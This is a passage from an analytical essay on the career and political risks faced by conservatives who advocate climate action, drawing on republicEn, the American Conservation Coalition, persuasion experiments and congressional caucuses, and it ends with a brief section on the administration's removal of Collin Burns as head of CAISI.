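The university gives Inglis a job and a platform after his defeat, so he can keep arguing for a carbon tax without needing votes. He takes the argument to conservative audiences, who recognize him as one of their own. In The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*, he calls this speaking "the language of conservatism". Some of his listeners then tell their representatives they want action, and the representatives conclude that it is safer to speak up. "Politicians typically follow; they don't lead," Inglis wrote to supporters in a January 2026 letter on republicEn's website.

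In July 2018, when Carlos Curbelo introduced his carbon tax, Bozmoski said that 100 callers in each of "50 of the right congressional districts" would bring a rush of enthusiasm for the bill. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups, quotes the remark. His plan required 5,000 callers, and republicEn had 5,890 members, or about 14 per district if spread evenly over the country's 435 districts. To supply the calls from its own membership, republicEn would have needed 85 percent of its members to live in the right 50 districts and call.

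The idea has some merit, since aides often judge local opinion by who calls. But a member who fears losing a primary as Inglis did needs to know how many people will turn out to vote, and phone calls can't establish that.

The university connection also limits how republicEn can help a member of Congress who is under attack. Its host center cannot lobby, according to InfluenceWatch, and American charities may not spend money on election campaigns. When the American Energy Alliance bought advertisements attacking Curbelo, republicEn could praise him but not buy advertisements supporting his reelection.

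Reaching the audience was also slow work. Euronews followed Inglis through South Carolina in August 2018, at the start of a 14-stop tour. A Republican club in Mount Pleasant gave him only five minutes because it had so much other business. Fewer than 20 people came to a Republican women's dinner that evening, where a builder named Carroll O'Neal suggested that the tilt of the Earth's axis explained recent warming. O'Neal thought Inglis seemed nice but said he "has got to get off this Al Gore deal". Cadets at The Citadel, a military college, were friendlier. Inglis spoke to about 70 of them, 93 percent of whom were Republicans, and the president of the campus Republican society said a carbon tax with a rebate might work.

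Eight years later Inglis was still making these visits. He spoke to a county Republican gathering in Georgia on November 5, 2026, and was due at a Republican women's club in Columbia, South Carolina, five days later, according to republicEn's *EcoRight Outlook* (2026). Local Republicans are evidently more willing to hear him than "virtual exile" suggests. But inviting him to speak over dinner is a modest kind of acceptance, because it doesn't require anyone there to defend him in a primary.

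### An award for losing

On May 3, 2015, the John F. Kennedy Library Foundation gave Inglis its Profile in Courage Award, named after the president's book about political courage. The journalist Al Hunt, who led the selection committee, said the choice was one of the easiest in recent years. *Republican vows to fight political inaction on climate* (Cusick, 2015) reports that Hunt admired Inglis for studying climate science after dismissing it in the 1990s, and for admitting he had been wrong. Inglis said he was stunned, and joked that he'd had five years to reflect on his sense of courage.

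The award brought him publicity and standing, and it presumably made foundations more willing to talk to him. The next year, Politico ranked him and Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist who advised his initiative, 46th on a list of people transforming American politics, according to the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *republicEn*.

The award was a much more doubtful asset among Republicans. WBUR (2015) reported that Kennedy's grandson, Jack Schlossberg, presented it and praised Inglis's "courageous decision to sacrifice his political career". A Republican congressman considering whether to support a carbon tax could only take that as confirmation that he would lose his seat and get only praise from the Kennedys in return. Schlossberg's tribute also assumed that climate had ended Inglis's career, which the evidence from 2010 supports only in part. The foundation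 was more careful. It said that Inglis had known the potential consequences and that he lost in June 2010, but it did not explicitly connect the two.

Praise from Democrats can also lead Republicans to stop seeing a conservative messenger as one of their own. InfluenceWatch writes of Inglis's "alleged political martyrdom" and lists the flattering coverage it earned him in left-wing media. Cusick also mentions considerable scorn for Inglis from some fellow Republicans. Inglis seemed to enjoy the role at times, and described himself to Cusick as "a heretic running through the streets".

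### A month of ads in Missouri and Georgia

The best evidence that conservative speakers can change conservative minds comes from a field experiment that Matthew Goldberg, Abel Gustafson, Seth Rosenthal and Anthony Leiserowitz published in 2021. According to The Journalist's Resource, they randomly divided the zip codes of two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta, into two groups, and ran online video ads in only one group from July 19 to August 20, 2019. The speakers were Inglis; Hayhoe, an evangelical Christian; Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general; and Jerry Taylor, a Republican who ran a centrist think tank. In his video, Inglis said that acting on climate need not mean bigger government.

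The researchers surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign and a different 1,600 afterward, 540 of them Republicans. People in the treated zip codes had received an average of about seven videos.

| Share of Republicans who said that | No ads | Ads |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33% | 40% |
| Humans are causing it | 19% | 29% |
| It will harm future generations | 25% | 41% |

If the 540 Republicans were split evenly between the two groups, the margin of error on each difference is roughly 8 points. It is probably somewhat larger, because the researchers assigned whole zip codes to each group and neighbors tend to resemble each other. The 7-point gap on whether warming is real could therefore be due to chance, but the 16-point gap on future generations almost certainly isn't.

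These are big effects for ads that people scroll past. Aggarwal et al. (2023) warn that survey experiments may exaggerate the power of advertising because participants are unusually attentive and may guess what the researchers want. Goldberg and his colleagues largely avoided that problem by delivering the ads separately from the survey. But their study doesn't show how long the effect lasts, because the second survey came straight after the campaign. In *Tailoring climate change messaging for conservatives could shift understanding of crisis* (Jacobo, 2021), Goldberg says it is hard to persuade people durably through such "shallow engagement".

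The ads also went to the Republicans who were easiest to persuade. An advertising company aimed them at conservatives it classed as neither alarmed about climate change nor dismissive of it, and the researchers chose mixed districts because people there hear more opposing views. Grist notes that the effect may be weaker in deep-red territory, which is where members most fear a primary. Greenville and Spartanburg are far less politically mixed than the suburbs of Atlanta. Because there were four speakers, the results don't show how much of the effect came from Inglis.

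### Corrections from Republican politicians

In 2018 University of Connecticut researchers reported a more direct test of whether the speaker's party matters. They recruited 1,338 people online, about a fifth of them Republicans, and had them all read an article in which Senator James Inhofe called climate science unsettled. For all but a control group, the article continued with a correction. The researchers attributed it to scientists, Democrats or Republicans, but kept the facts and the closing quotation the same. One of the named Republicans was Chris Smith of New Jersey, who had voted for Waxman–Markey in 2009. The correction attributed to Republicans was the most persuasive.

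A pilot study with 969 people gives an idea of the size of the effect, although its corrections differed in wording as well as source. On a ten-point scale of belief that the climate is changing, Republicans who read only a denial averaged 6.4. The average was 6.5 for those who also read a correction from Democrats, 7.2 for those who read one from scientists and 7.6 for those who read one from fellow Republicans. Each group had only about 50 or 60 Republicans, so the gap between 7.2 and 7.6 could easily be due to chance, though this is much less likely for the gap between 6.4 and 7.6.

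According to Euronews, the researchers suggested that people may believe Republicans on climate change because they are taking a political risk. That is encouraging for Inglis, who was clearly not telling his voters what they wanted to hear. But it creates a problem for republicEn. If speaking up is persuasive partly because it is risky, Republicans who reduce the risk for others also make them slightly less persuasive.

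### Inglis's words from an invented congressman

Jack Zhou, then a doctoral student at Duke, got the opposite result in *Full of Hot Air?* (Zhou 2016). In early 2014, he surveyed 476 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents (478 in his later account). A control group read one neutral sentence about climate change. Everyone else read one of eight versions of a paragraph in which Jay Goreham, an invented former congressman, urged the government to act. Zhou varied Goreham's party and his argument across the versions. Respondents then rated their agreement that the government should immediately increase regulation of the highest-emitting industries, that it should immediately increase taxes on them, and that government action is the best way to deal with climate change. Zhou added the three ratings into a score from 0 to 18.

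The free-market version comes closest to testing republicEn's own message, because Zhou took its quotation from Inglis. Goreham said that fixing "market distortions" and holding energy producers accountable would let the country address climate change and grow "a free-enterprise economy".

The table shows how far each version moved support for government action compared with the control group, which averaged 8.6. "Interested" respondents are the 37 percent who said they were very or extremely interested in politics.

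| Argument | All, Republican speaker | All, Democratic speaker | Interested, Republican speaker | Interested, Democratic speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free markets | −1.8 | −0.8 | −4.1 | −2.0 |
| National security | −2.5 | −2.3 | −3.9 | −4.9 |
| Helping the poor | −0.2 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −5.0 |
| Natural disasters | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.3 | −2.9 |

Every number is negative, which Zhou calls a backfire. Zhou attributes it to motivated reasoning, in which people who strongly identify with a party silently argue against whatever threatens its position and end up surer of that position. The effect was largest among people who follow politics closely, as the theory predicts. Across all eight versions combined, the drop was 3.2 points for them and 0.2 for the other respondents.

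The Republican label hardly helped. Averaged over the four arguments, support fell by 1.2 points when Goreham was labeled a Republican and by 1.5 when he was labeled a Democrat. With Inglis's own argument, the Republican did worse, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

Zhou's case is weaker than the uniformly negative results suggest. The margin of error on each figure is about 2 points for all respondents and 3 for the interested ones, who numbered only about 19 per version. The combined drop of 1.3 points for the whole sample is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.073). The eight results also aren't independent, since Zhou compared all of them with the same control group of about 53 people. If that group happened to be unusually friendly to climate policy, every version would look like a backfire. Zhou also gave his congressman a name beginning with "Gore", which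 probably made the versions less persuasive.

Still, Singh and Swanson (2017) reported a similar result in *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*. They tested arguments about national security, human rights and the environment, and found that such arguments can lead Republicans to rate climate policy as less important.

### Why the three experiments disagree

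Much of the conflict arises because the researchers measured different things. Goldberg's team and the Connecticut researchers measured beliefs about the climate. Zhou measured support for regulation, taxes and government action, which many Republicans dislike whatever they think of the science. A voter can learn from a general that warming is real and still not want to pay more for gasoline. *Counteracting climate denial*, a review of experiments, supports this reading. It found that military speakers raised conservatives' concern and belief but not their support for policies to cut emissions. Among conservative students, however, both military speakers and conservative politicians could increase support for such policies too.

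The audiences also differed. Goldberg's ads went to conservatives in the middle on climate, whereas the backfire Zhou found came almost entirely from Republicans who were very interested in politics. Both results can be right, and together they are bad news for a member in a safe seat, because people who follow politics closely are also the most likely to vote in a primary.

The comparison groups also matter. The Connecticut researchers compared a correction with an uncorrected denial, so part of the gain probably came from undoing the damage Inhofe's statement had just done. Zhou compared an argument with a neutral sentence, so there was no damage to undo. Finally, Keys and Hayhoe are real people with military and religious credentials, and they appeared on video repeatedly for a month. Goreham was only a name in one paragraph, and his sole credential was having once been in Congress, which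 few Republicans admire.

Zhou concluded in a commentary for the website RealClimate that reaching Republicans may be an inefficient use of political resources, and that advocates might do better with the many Democrats and independents who think the effects of climate change are still far off. That makes sense for winning more votes for climate policy in general elections, but it would not help a Republican in a closed primary, where Democrats and independents cannot vote.

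Speakers like Inglis can probably change what some moderate Republicans believe, at least for a few weeks, but there is little sign so far that they can persuade committed Republicans to support a carbon tax. The experiments did not test republicEn's usual work of talks, podcasts and newsletters, and the group is too small to have moved national opinion noticeably. Polling cited by The Christian Science Monitor found that concern about warming had risen by 16 percent among registered voters over the decade to 2021, but by only 6 percent among Republicans. republicEn existed for most of that decade, but there is no way to tell whether the rise among Republicans would have been even smaller without it.

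### The case against Inglis from the free-market right

Some of republicEn's fiercest critics share its stated belief in free markets. A few days after the 2014 relaunch, Robert Bradley, who writes for a free-market energy blog, suggested a new name for the group in *RepublicEn or RepublicEnron?* (Bradley, 2014). He pointed out that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in scandal in 2001, had been an early supporter of regulating carbon dioxide. He also argued that a carbon tax gives the government "a wholly new revenue source", that Republican voters had repeatedly rejected the idea, and that Inglis therefore belonged with left-wing Democrats or the Green Party.

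The objection about revenue is the serious one. Inglis would answer that a tax swap leaves the government no bigger. But a later Congress could keep the carbon tax and raise payroll taxes again, and a simple majority could repeal the two-thirds rule in his 2009 bill. Conservatives have reason to distrust the promise, and no messenger will reassure them.

Bradley's other argument is circular, because he assumes that a Republican opposes carbon taxes and concludes that Inglis is not a Republican. It may still be effective politics, since republicEn's method depends on audiences accepting Inglis as one of their own. InfluenceWatch attacks the same point when it calls republicEn "nominally right-leaning" and lists the donors to its host center, such as the Energy Foundation and the Sea Change Foundation, as left-wing. Those donors do mostly support environmental causes. Inglis had few alternatives,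 given how little of the money for climate work goes to conservative groups and how quickly conservative donors had left him in 2010, but relying on these donors gave critics their best evidence that his campaign isn't conservative.

### Silence in Congress

Inglis relaunched his project in November 2014, just after Republicans won the Senate. In the launch post, which Bradley reprinted, he called the result "a huge opportunity for real conservative reform". His letter of January 2026 was more sober. He wrote that Congress had swept away the clean energy incentives, that President Trump had called climate change a hoax at the United Nations, and that "Republicans in Congress who care about climate were silent."

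He was slightly harsh on the 21 who signed the letter defending the tax credits, although they too gave in eventually.

Inglis still thought that pressure had to come from the grassroots. He also wrote that members would speak when "cracks in the MAGA base signal that it's safer", which would depend far more on Trump's standing than on anything republicEn did. His examples of progress included Jen Kiggans, who defended offshore wind in her Virginia district, and Buddy Carter, who took an interest in a Hyundai electric vehicle plant in Georgia. Both were defending local investments rather than a carbon tax, and neither will be in the next House.

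republicEn has little to show for its efforts to protect politicians. There is no clear case of a member who survived a primary because of its work. Six years after its launch, fewer House Republicans declined to denounce a carbon tax than had voted for cap-and-trade in 2009. republicEn is not to blame for that, since it was working with a million dollars a year against a president, the party's House leaders and most of the conservative movement. But in 2025, the support available to a member who voted for climate action still consisted mainly of encouragement.

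### A career for a few people

republicEn has done best at something its founders rarely mention, which is keeping conservatives employed. Inglis has now run it for 14 years, two years longer than he served in Congress. Bozmoski spent almost a decade there before moving to DEPLOY/US, where one of his tasks was to go on advising republicEn. He told Hopkinson, in *Interview with Alex Bozmoski*, that environmental organizations exist almost exclusively to push and guide progressives and Democrats. A conservative who wanted to work on climate in 2012 thus had very few places to apply. DEPLOY/US made grants to 31 organizations in 2026, and although not all of them are conservative, that is the beginning of a job market.

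This job market has its own risks because a few donors provide much of the money. If the George Mason grants were for republicEn, DEPLOY/US gave it less than half as much in 2025 as in 2023. Someone who works there no longer depends on primary voters but does depend on foundations, whose priorities also change.

Inglis's path would be hard for a less prominent person to follow. Harvard, Duke and George Mason wanted a former six-term congressman with a remarkable story, which included his defeat. An aide who loses a job over the same issue has no such story. Six positions at a university in Virginia also could not have employed even one defeated member's entire staff.

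## The American Conservation Coalition and other conservative youth groups

republicEn asks conservatives to accept a carbon tax. The students who founded the American Conservation Coalition (ACC) in 2017 never asked for one. Their leader, Benji Backer, was in his first year of college. He had wanted to work in Republican politics since he was 10, when he watched John McCain debate Barack Obama and asked his parents whether he could volunteer for McCain, as he told Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future.

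Backer criticized both parties from early on. In *Statement of Mr. Benji Backer* (2019), he told Congress that Democrats were spreading "false doomsday scenarios" and that Republicans were guilty of "stagnant inaction" and denial. He asked for policies that would limit climate change "without an increase in taxes and big government".

### What counts as a member

ACC first counted campuses and later switched to counting people. The revenue figures below come from its tax returns, collected in ProPublica's *American Conservation Coalition Inc*.

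| Year | Revenue | Size, by ACC's own count |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $149,350 | – |
| 2019 | $324,605 | More than 120 campuses |
| 2020 | $1,434,657 | 220 campuses |
| 2021 | $1,663,512 | About 5,000 members |
| 2022 | $2,223,553 | – |
| 2023 | $4,819,045 | – |
| 2024 | $5,070,918 | About 60,000 members |
| 2025 | $7,424,795 | 100,000 members |

Green (2026), in *How a Republican Conservation Group Became a Data Center Booster*, put the membership at roughly 150,000 this November.

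The American Conservation Coalition's *ACC Reaches 100,000 Grassroots Members in 2025* (2026) does not define a member. The group's website has a sign-up form and mentions no dues, so the total may count everyone who has filled in a form. ACC gained about 40,000 members in 2025 and held nearly 500 events. Recruiting them all at events would have required about 80 sign-ups per event, so many of the new members probably joined online.

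Most members don't seem to be very active. ACC Action (2025), the group's lobbying arm, reported on its tax return that its activists sent "hundreds of letters" to Congress in 2024. Even if 900 different people had each sent one, they would have made up only 1.5 percent of the membership.

Still, 100,000 members would be about 230 per congressional district, while republicEn had 14 per district in 2018. That would be plenty to influence a local party. Lexington County's Republicans, for example, censured Lindsey Graham by a vote of only 13 to 7. But most ACC members are students and young professionals, who tend to live near campuses and in big cities and seldom sit on county committees.

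### From a campus chapter to a salary

A conservative student who cared about the environment in 2017 was likely to feel out of place among both environmentalists and other conservatives. *Can Conservatives Go Green?* (Plath, 2026) describes Clare Ath, a conservative Catholic who spent a summer as a backpacking guide in Colorado about a decade ago. The people she met there were mostly secular and progressive, and she wondered whether the outdoors had a place for someone like her. Karly Matthews, a journalism student at Temple University, was bothered that other conservatives never talked about the environment.

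ACC's campus chapters gave people like Matthews a group in which they did not have to choose between conservative politics and concern for the environment. She joined in 2018 and had what she called "a light-bulb moment" when she heard that economic growth and conservation could go together, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *These college conservatives say climate change is real*. By the time she graduated in 2020, she was working for ACC as a communications director. In 2025 she was its vice president of communications and earned $118,018, one of seven employees who made more than $100,000. Backer drew no salary until 2020.

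The group also takes care to look conservative on subjects other than climate. Danielle Franz, the chief executive, writes about motherhood, and in September she published an opinion piece explaining why she doesn't worry about her child's carbon footprint. She calls conservation "a natural extension of our worldview". ACC's conservatism on other subjects may well protect it, as fighting federal spending protected Jeff Flake, by giving conservatives other reasons to trust it. Franz said in *Green group looks to use its clout with Republicans* (Cama, 2025) that for a long time the people asking conservatives to engage on climate were not "voices that they identified with".

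A Republican can support ACC's policies with very little difficulty. In January 2025, Grist listed the top three as more nuclear power, faster permits for energy projects, and beating China by producing energy of every kind, including oil and gas. ACC backed the nuclear and minerals provisions of the Democrats' 2022 climate law but not the law as a whole. A student who promotes this program is unlikely to offend a Republican employer, even if the student also says, as ACC does, that humans are warming the planet.

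ACC has also sought out friendly officeholders. In 2019 Andrew Wheeler, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under President Trump, signed an agreement to involve young environmental leaders in the agency's programs. ACC Action can endorse candidates, which republicEn cannot do because it is part of a university. It endorsed 42 "environmental champions" in 2024, and 36 of them won. That 86 percent success rate is little evidence of the endorsement's value, since 96 percent of House members who ran for reelection that year kept their seats.

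Conservative climate groups can lose this kind of access when the politician who provided it loses power. Kevin McCarthy, as the House Republican leader, wanted the party to acknowledge climate change because he feared losing a generation of younger voters. When Republican rebels removed him as speaker in October 2023, Axios reported that conservative climate groups risked being "left out in the cold". McCarthy had given them only limited political support. He was unwilling to endorse a carbon tax, and spending bills drafted under him would have cut many renewable energy programs.

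### Members who become aides

Stephen Perkins, ACC's chief operating officer, told Grist that "a lot of our members are in government offices." He said it was now hard to walk into a member of Congress's office without finding someone "in the front room" who knew the group from college.

Nobody outside ACC appears to have counted these aides. Eli Lehrer, who runs the center-right R Street Institute, told Grist that ACC's local support gives it influence in Washington, but he gave no number. Perkins's claim is at least arithmetically plausible. There were about 270 Republican offices in the House and Senate in early 2025. To have a former member in nine out of ten of them, ACC would have needed about 240 people, equal to 0.4 percent of its membership.

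The claim is also narrower than it sounds, because the people in the front room of a congressional office are usually interns and junior assistants with little say over policy. ACC recruits heavily among College Republicans, and Republican offices hire from the same pool, so many of these aides would probably have got their jobs without ACC. Even so, if Perkins is roughly right, membership did not keep them from being hired, which is what a student worried about a career most needs to know.

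### The Conservative Climate Caucus

In 2020 Backer and Chris Barnard, now ACC's president, went hiking in Utah with John Curtis, then a House member. Their conversation gave Curtis the idea for the Conservative Climate Caucus. In February 2021 ACC helped organize a conservative climate summit with 25 Republican members of Congress, and Curtis launched the caucus that June. Backer told Fortune (*Benji Backer*, 2021) that his group had been instrumental in forming it.

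According to Grist, Curtis wanted House Republicans to have a safe place to discuss the climate with colleagues. A Republican who joined Carlos Curbelo's earlier caucus had to pair with a Democrat and could be accused of working with the other side. Curtis's caucus is for Republicans only, and joining it does not commit a member to supporting any bill.

The caucus's size made its members safer. By January 2025 it had 81 members, more than a third of House Republicans. An advocacy group with enough money to back four primary challengers could target two-thirds of the six House Republicans who declined to denounce a carbon tax in 2018, but only about 5 percent of the caucus.

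Caucus members have been more willing than other Republicans to support green technology but have generally opposed direct limits on emissions. Axios (2025) reported that in January 2025 the chair, Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa, asked colleagues to keep five tax credits that had benefited her state, including those for clean fuels, carbon storage and low-carbon electricity. In July she voted for the bill that cut the credits back. A clean energy group promptly targeted her and six other House Republicans in an advertising campaign costing at least $1 million, according to E&E News' *Ads slam at-risk Republicans for ‘beautiful’ vote*.

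Only two House Republicans voted against that bill. Members evidently felt safe discussing climate change among themselves but were still unwilling to defy their party in a recorded vote. A caucus also cannot protect its members from the other party's voters. After this year's departures and defeats, at most 48 of the caucus's 66 members can return to the House. Curtis, who moved to the Senate in 2024, was still hopeful about the movement on the eve of the vote, according to KSL's *Conservative climate group faces a midterm reckoning* (2026).

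### The students who kept the carbon tax

More than 25 current and former leaders of state College Republican federations founded another group, Young Conservatives for Carbon Dividends, to promote a harder policy. The Baker-Shultz plan, named after two Republican former secretaries of state, would tax carbon and return the money to households in equal payments. In March 2020, The Christian Science Monitor's *Can these young conservatives tug Republicans toward climate action?* described Kiera O'Brien, the group's founding president and then a Harvard senior, arguing for the tax at conservative conferences.

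The founders of Young Conservatives for Carbon Dividends had better party credentials than most ACC members, and Trent Lott, a former Republican Senate leader, praised them, but the group failed to attract lasting support. In 2023 it raised no money and spent $15,114, according to its *Short Form Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. ACC spent nearly 270 times as much that year. The group ended the year with less than $5,000, and its president, George Behrakis, was working 20 hours a week without pay. He was still president when Roa (2025) interviewed him for *George Behrakis* in March 2025, but he was also chief strategy officer of another organization, the Climate Solutions Action Fund. The group's website was still promoting the plan in late 2025.

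Yet there is no sign that supporting the tax hurt its supporters' careers. O'Brien, who had campaigned for a carbon tax in college, left in 2021 to work full-time on climate and energy policy for Senator Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican. Young Conservatives for Carbon Dividends' *YCCD Leadership Team Transition* announced her move and the arrival of Alex Crispin, who had recently been an organizer for the Republican National Committee and the Trump campaign. Another employee had come from the Massachusetts Republican Party.

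These few cases are weak evidence, especially since the group had reason to announce its successes but not to mention a member who could not find work. But the contrast with Inglis makes sense, because Sullivan could hire O'Brien for her knowledge of energy without adopting the tax she supported, and few of his voters would ever hear of her. The unpopular policy seems to have hurt mainly the organization, which ran out of money. A student could safely spend two years there but would have struggled to find a permanent job in the same cause.

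The funding may have stopped for other reasons. Donors had less reason to fund carbon tax campaigns of any kind after Democrats chose tax credits for their 2022 climate law.

### ACC's record since 2025

ACC's leaders congratulated Trump on his 2024 victory and saw a chance to achieve an "America-first climate strategy". The group and TikTok hosted a party for influencers the night before his inauguration. Three of his choices for senior posts already had ties to the group. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, had spoken at its summit and hosted a fundraiser for it. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, had held a town hall with Barnard while running for president. ACC had endorsed Lee Zeldin, the head of the EPA, for reelection to Congress.

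Despite these friendships, Congress eliminated most of the clean energy tax credits after ACC and Backer's newer group, Nature Is Nonpartisan, put $2.65 million into a campaign to preserve them, according to The Daily Climate's *Conservatives confront Trump land trades and climate rollbacks*.

That summer Wright's department published a report that emphasized disagreements among climate scientists. The American Conservation Coalition's *Response to Docket No. DOE-HQ-2025-0207* (2025) called the department's efforts "admirable" and agreed that many people had exaggerated the worst-case scenarios, but it also said that heatwaves, droughts and rising seas were "a real challenge" and that "reducing emissions is needed". In 2011 Fred Upton would not even say that the warming was man-made, whereas ACC politely contradicted a Republican administration on a more basic point and kept its access. By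 Green's count, ACC and its lobbying arm have hosted at least three events headlined by cabinet secretaries since 2025.

On other subjects, the group has given up a good deal to stay on friendly terms with the administration. It did not object when the administration cut the National Park Service and the Forest Service, even though it is a conservation group. Franz told Cama she was "cautiously optimistic" that the cuts would benefit those agencies.

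ACC's main cause this year has been the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which awaits a vote in the House. The bill would make it easier to build transmission lines, pipelines and public transit, according to Heatmap. Opponents say it would also speed up the construction of data centers. ACC spent $300,000 lobbying for this bill and another one, and has received money from Amazon, the AI company Anthropic, ExxonMobil and the oil company Continental Resources. Green, who writes for DeSmog, a website critical of the fossil fuel industry, presents ACC as a conservation group that is becoming a booster for its donors.

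The money is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't explain the group's support for faster permits. ACC backed two earlier permitting bills and named permitting reform a top priority before Trump took office. Its promotion of data centers is more recent and harder to connect with its founding purpose, though in its report on them ACC urges companies to invest in nuclear, geothermal and renewable power. Matthews told Green that permitting reform "should not mean a negation of all environmental standards". America the Beautiful for All's *132 Organizations Oppose the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) argues that the bill would give the administration more power to carry out a harmful agenda.

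### Backer's move to Nature Is Nonpartisan

Backer stopped running ACC day to day in 2023, though he remains on its board. In January 2025 he launched Nature Is Nonpartisan, which tries to keep conservation out of party politics. He says he wanted to be able to make a difference whoever won the 2024 election.

His position had already shifted more than once. In 2020 he called himself a "Never Trump" conservative. In 2025 he helped write Trump's "Make America Beautiful Again" order, according to The New York Sun's *A Young Conservative’s Case for Environmental Activism*. The order set up a commission on public lands, wildlife and clean water. Later that year he admitted to Resources that the commission had not made much progress, because conservation was "a secondary priority" for the administration. The commission has since published a strategy, announced this year in the Department of the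 Interior's *President Trump’s Make America Beautiful Again Commission Launches Strategy to Champion Conservation*.

Backer had more success opposing a Republican plan. In the summer of 2025, Senator Mike Lee of Utah proposed selling about three million acres of federal land as part of Trump's tax bill. A congressman warned Backer before the plan became public. Backer posted photographs of himself in places that the bill would have made eligible for sale, and the post spread widely. The podcaster Joe Rogan and the outdoor companies Patagonia and REI also came out against the plan, and Lee dropped it. The official explanation was a technicality in the Senate's rules, but Backer says the real reason was that too many senators, including Republicans, opposed it. He then helped Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Tim Sheehy, a Republican, start a Senate conservation caucus with four members from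 each party.

Republicans resisted Lee's plan to sell public land but gave way on the tax credits, though both were in the same bill. Backer's account suggests this was because conservatives who hunt, hike and camp on public land objected loudly, so a Republican senator who opposed the sale was siding with part of the party's own base. Hardly any Republican voters were as attached to a production credit for low-carbon electricity. But Backer is describing his own victory, and a party can drop a land sale far more easily than it can give up money it needs for a tax cut.

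Leaders ignore conservation, he told Resources, because they don't expect voters to hold them accountable. For years ACC warned Republicans that they could lose young voters over the issue. Barnard said in a Rockefeller Foundation profile that older Republicans "are having to grapple with" it if they want to stay relevant. The profile cites a Gallup poll in which 69 percent of younger Republicans worried about the environment, compared with 46 percent of those 55 and over. But in 2024 young people moved toward the Republicans without the party adopting a climate policy, which gives it less reason to adopt one.

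### Less risk or safer work

ACC seems to have protected young conservatives partly by reducing the penalty for certain climate positions and partly by steering them toward positions that never carried a penalty.

Accepting climate science did become safer. Perkins remembers that in the early days it was hard "to even say 'climate' or 'environment' in conservative spaces". Matthew Burgess, an environmental economist at the University of Wyoming who studies how to make climate less partisan, told Grist that ACC is "probably easily the single most important advocacy group" behind whatever shift Republicans have made. He also points out that Burgum, Wright and Zeldin do not deny that humans are changing the climate. ACC may not deserve all the credit, since Axios dates the party's move away from outright denial to around 2018, when ACC's annual revenue was $149,350 and other groups were spending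 millions on lobbying.

Supporting nuclear power and faster permits was never politically dangerous for a Republican, but asking the party to accept a tax or limit on emissions still is, and ACC has done nothing to change that. Burgess told Cama that groups that support a carbon price, such as republicEn and the Citizens' Climate Lobby, lack ACC's credibility within the party. ACC may have that credibility partly because it does not advocate a carbon tax.

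Backer opposed higher taxes when ACC was tiny and had nothing to lose, and Burgess thinks its platform is close to what the median voter wants, so it would be unfair to say that the group sold out. It also didn't necessarily draw people away from stronger policies, since Matthews, for example, might well have gone into journalism without it.

Many environmentalists still find the platform inadequate. Divya Jain, who led a student environmental group at Penn State, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was "absolutely great" that ACC recognized climate change, but she would not accept natural gas as part of a clean climate plan. Franz says potential partnerships with other climate groups have collapsed over this kind of disagreement.

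Barnard replies that results matter more than words. If Republicans pass a bill that boosts nuclear power and clean energy for economic or security reasons, he counts it as a win. This can be a good argument. Suppose a carbon tax would cut emissions ten times as much as a permitting law but has a 1 percent chance of passing, while the permitting law has a 30 percent chance. The expected cut from the permitting law is then three times as large. But the calculation assumes the permitting law reduces emissions at all, and a law that speeds up pipelines along with transmission lines may not.

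By Barnard's standard, ACC's record is thin. It lobbied for the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up the licensing of nuclear reactors, but it was one of many supporters. In 2025 it lost the fight over the tax credits, which mattered much more to near-term emissions. Burgess praises ACC for getting Republicans to engage with climate change, which is closer to the words that Barnard considers less important.

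## Political risks for conservatives who work on AI risk policy

ACC's members could mostly avoid trouble by choosing climate positions their party already liked. Conservatives who want to prevent severe harm from AI can't yet do the same, because Republicans still disagree about the party's position on AI. The best-documented penalties so far have come from the Trump administration. In April it removed the new head of CAISI within days of his appointment because of where he had worked before. Two months earlier it had helped kill a Republican's bill in Utah, though the sponsor later won higher office.

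### Appointees and the Burns case

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the CAISI post after four days. The administration pushed him out because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns was asked to resign. Anthropic was then in open conflict with the administration. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

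The Commerce Department gave a milder account to the conservative Daily Signal. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. By this account, Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked Chris Fall instead. The two accounts differ on whether Burns lost a job or an offer, and the official did not mention Anthropic. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) was also careful about the motive, writing in an August letter to the department that "many believe" hostility toward Burns's former employer drove the decision.

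CAISI tests Anthropic's models, which is a legitimate reason to keep a recent Anthropic employee out of the job. But the department presumably knew where Burns had worked when it chose him, and the same objection would apply to his time at OpenAI.

None of these accounts describes Burns's politics, so the case can't show whether the administration treats conservatives differently. If the reports are right, he was penalized for his associations, since he had hardly had time to do anything objectionable in the post. A lifelong Republican with the same résumé would have had the same problem, though perhaps also more allies in the White House to ask for help.

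The penalty also depended on timing, and somebody deciding in 2024 whether to take a job at Anthropic could not have foreseen how the government's dealings with the company would shift. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's new model, Mythos Preview, in the same week that Burns lost the job. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that by June the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had helped reopen communication with the company. She had listened to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. But that same month, according to Straight Arrow, the Commerce Department made Anthropic block foreign users from its two strongest models on national security grounds.

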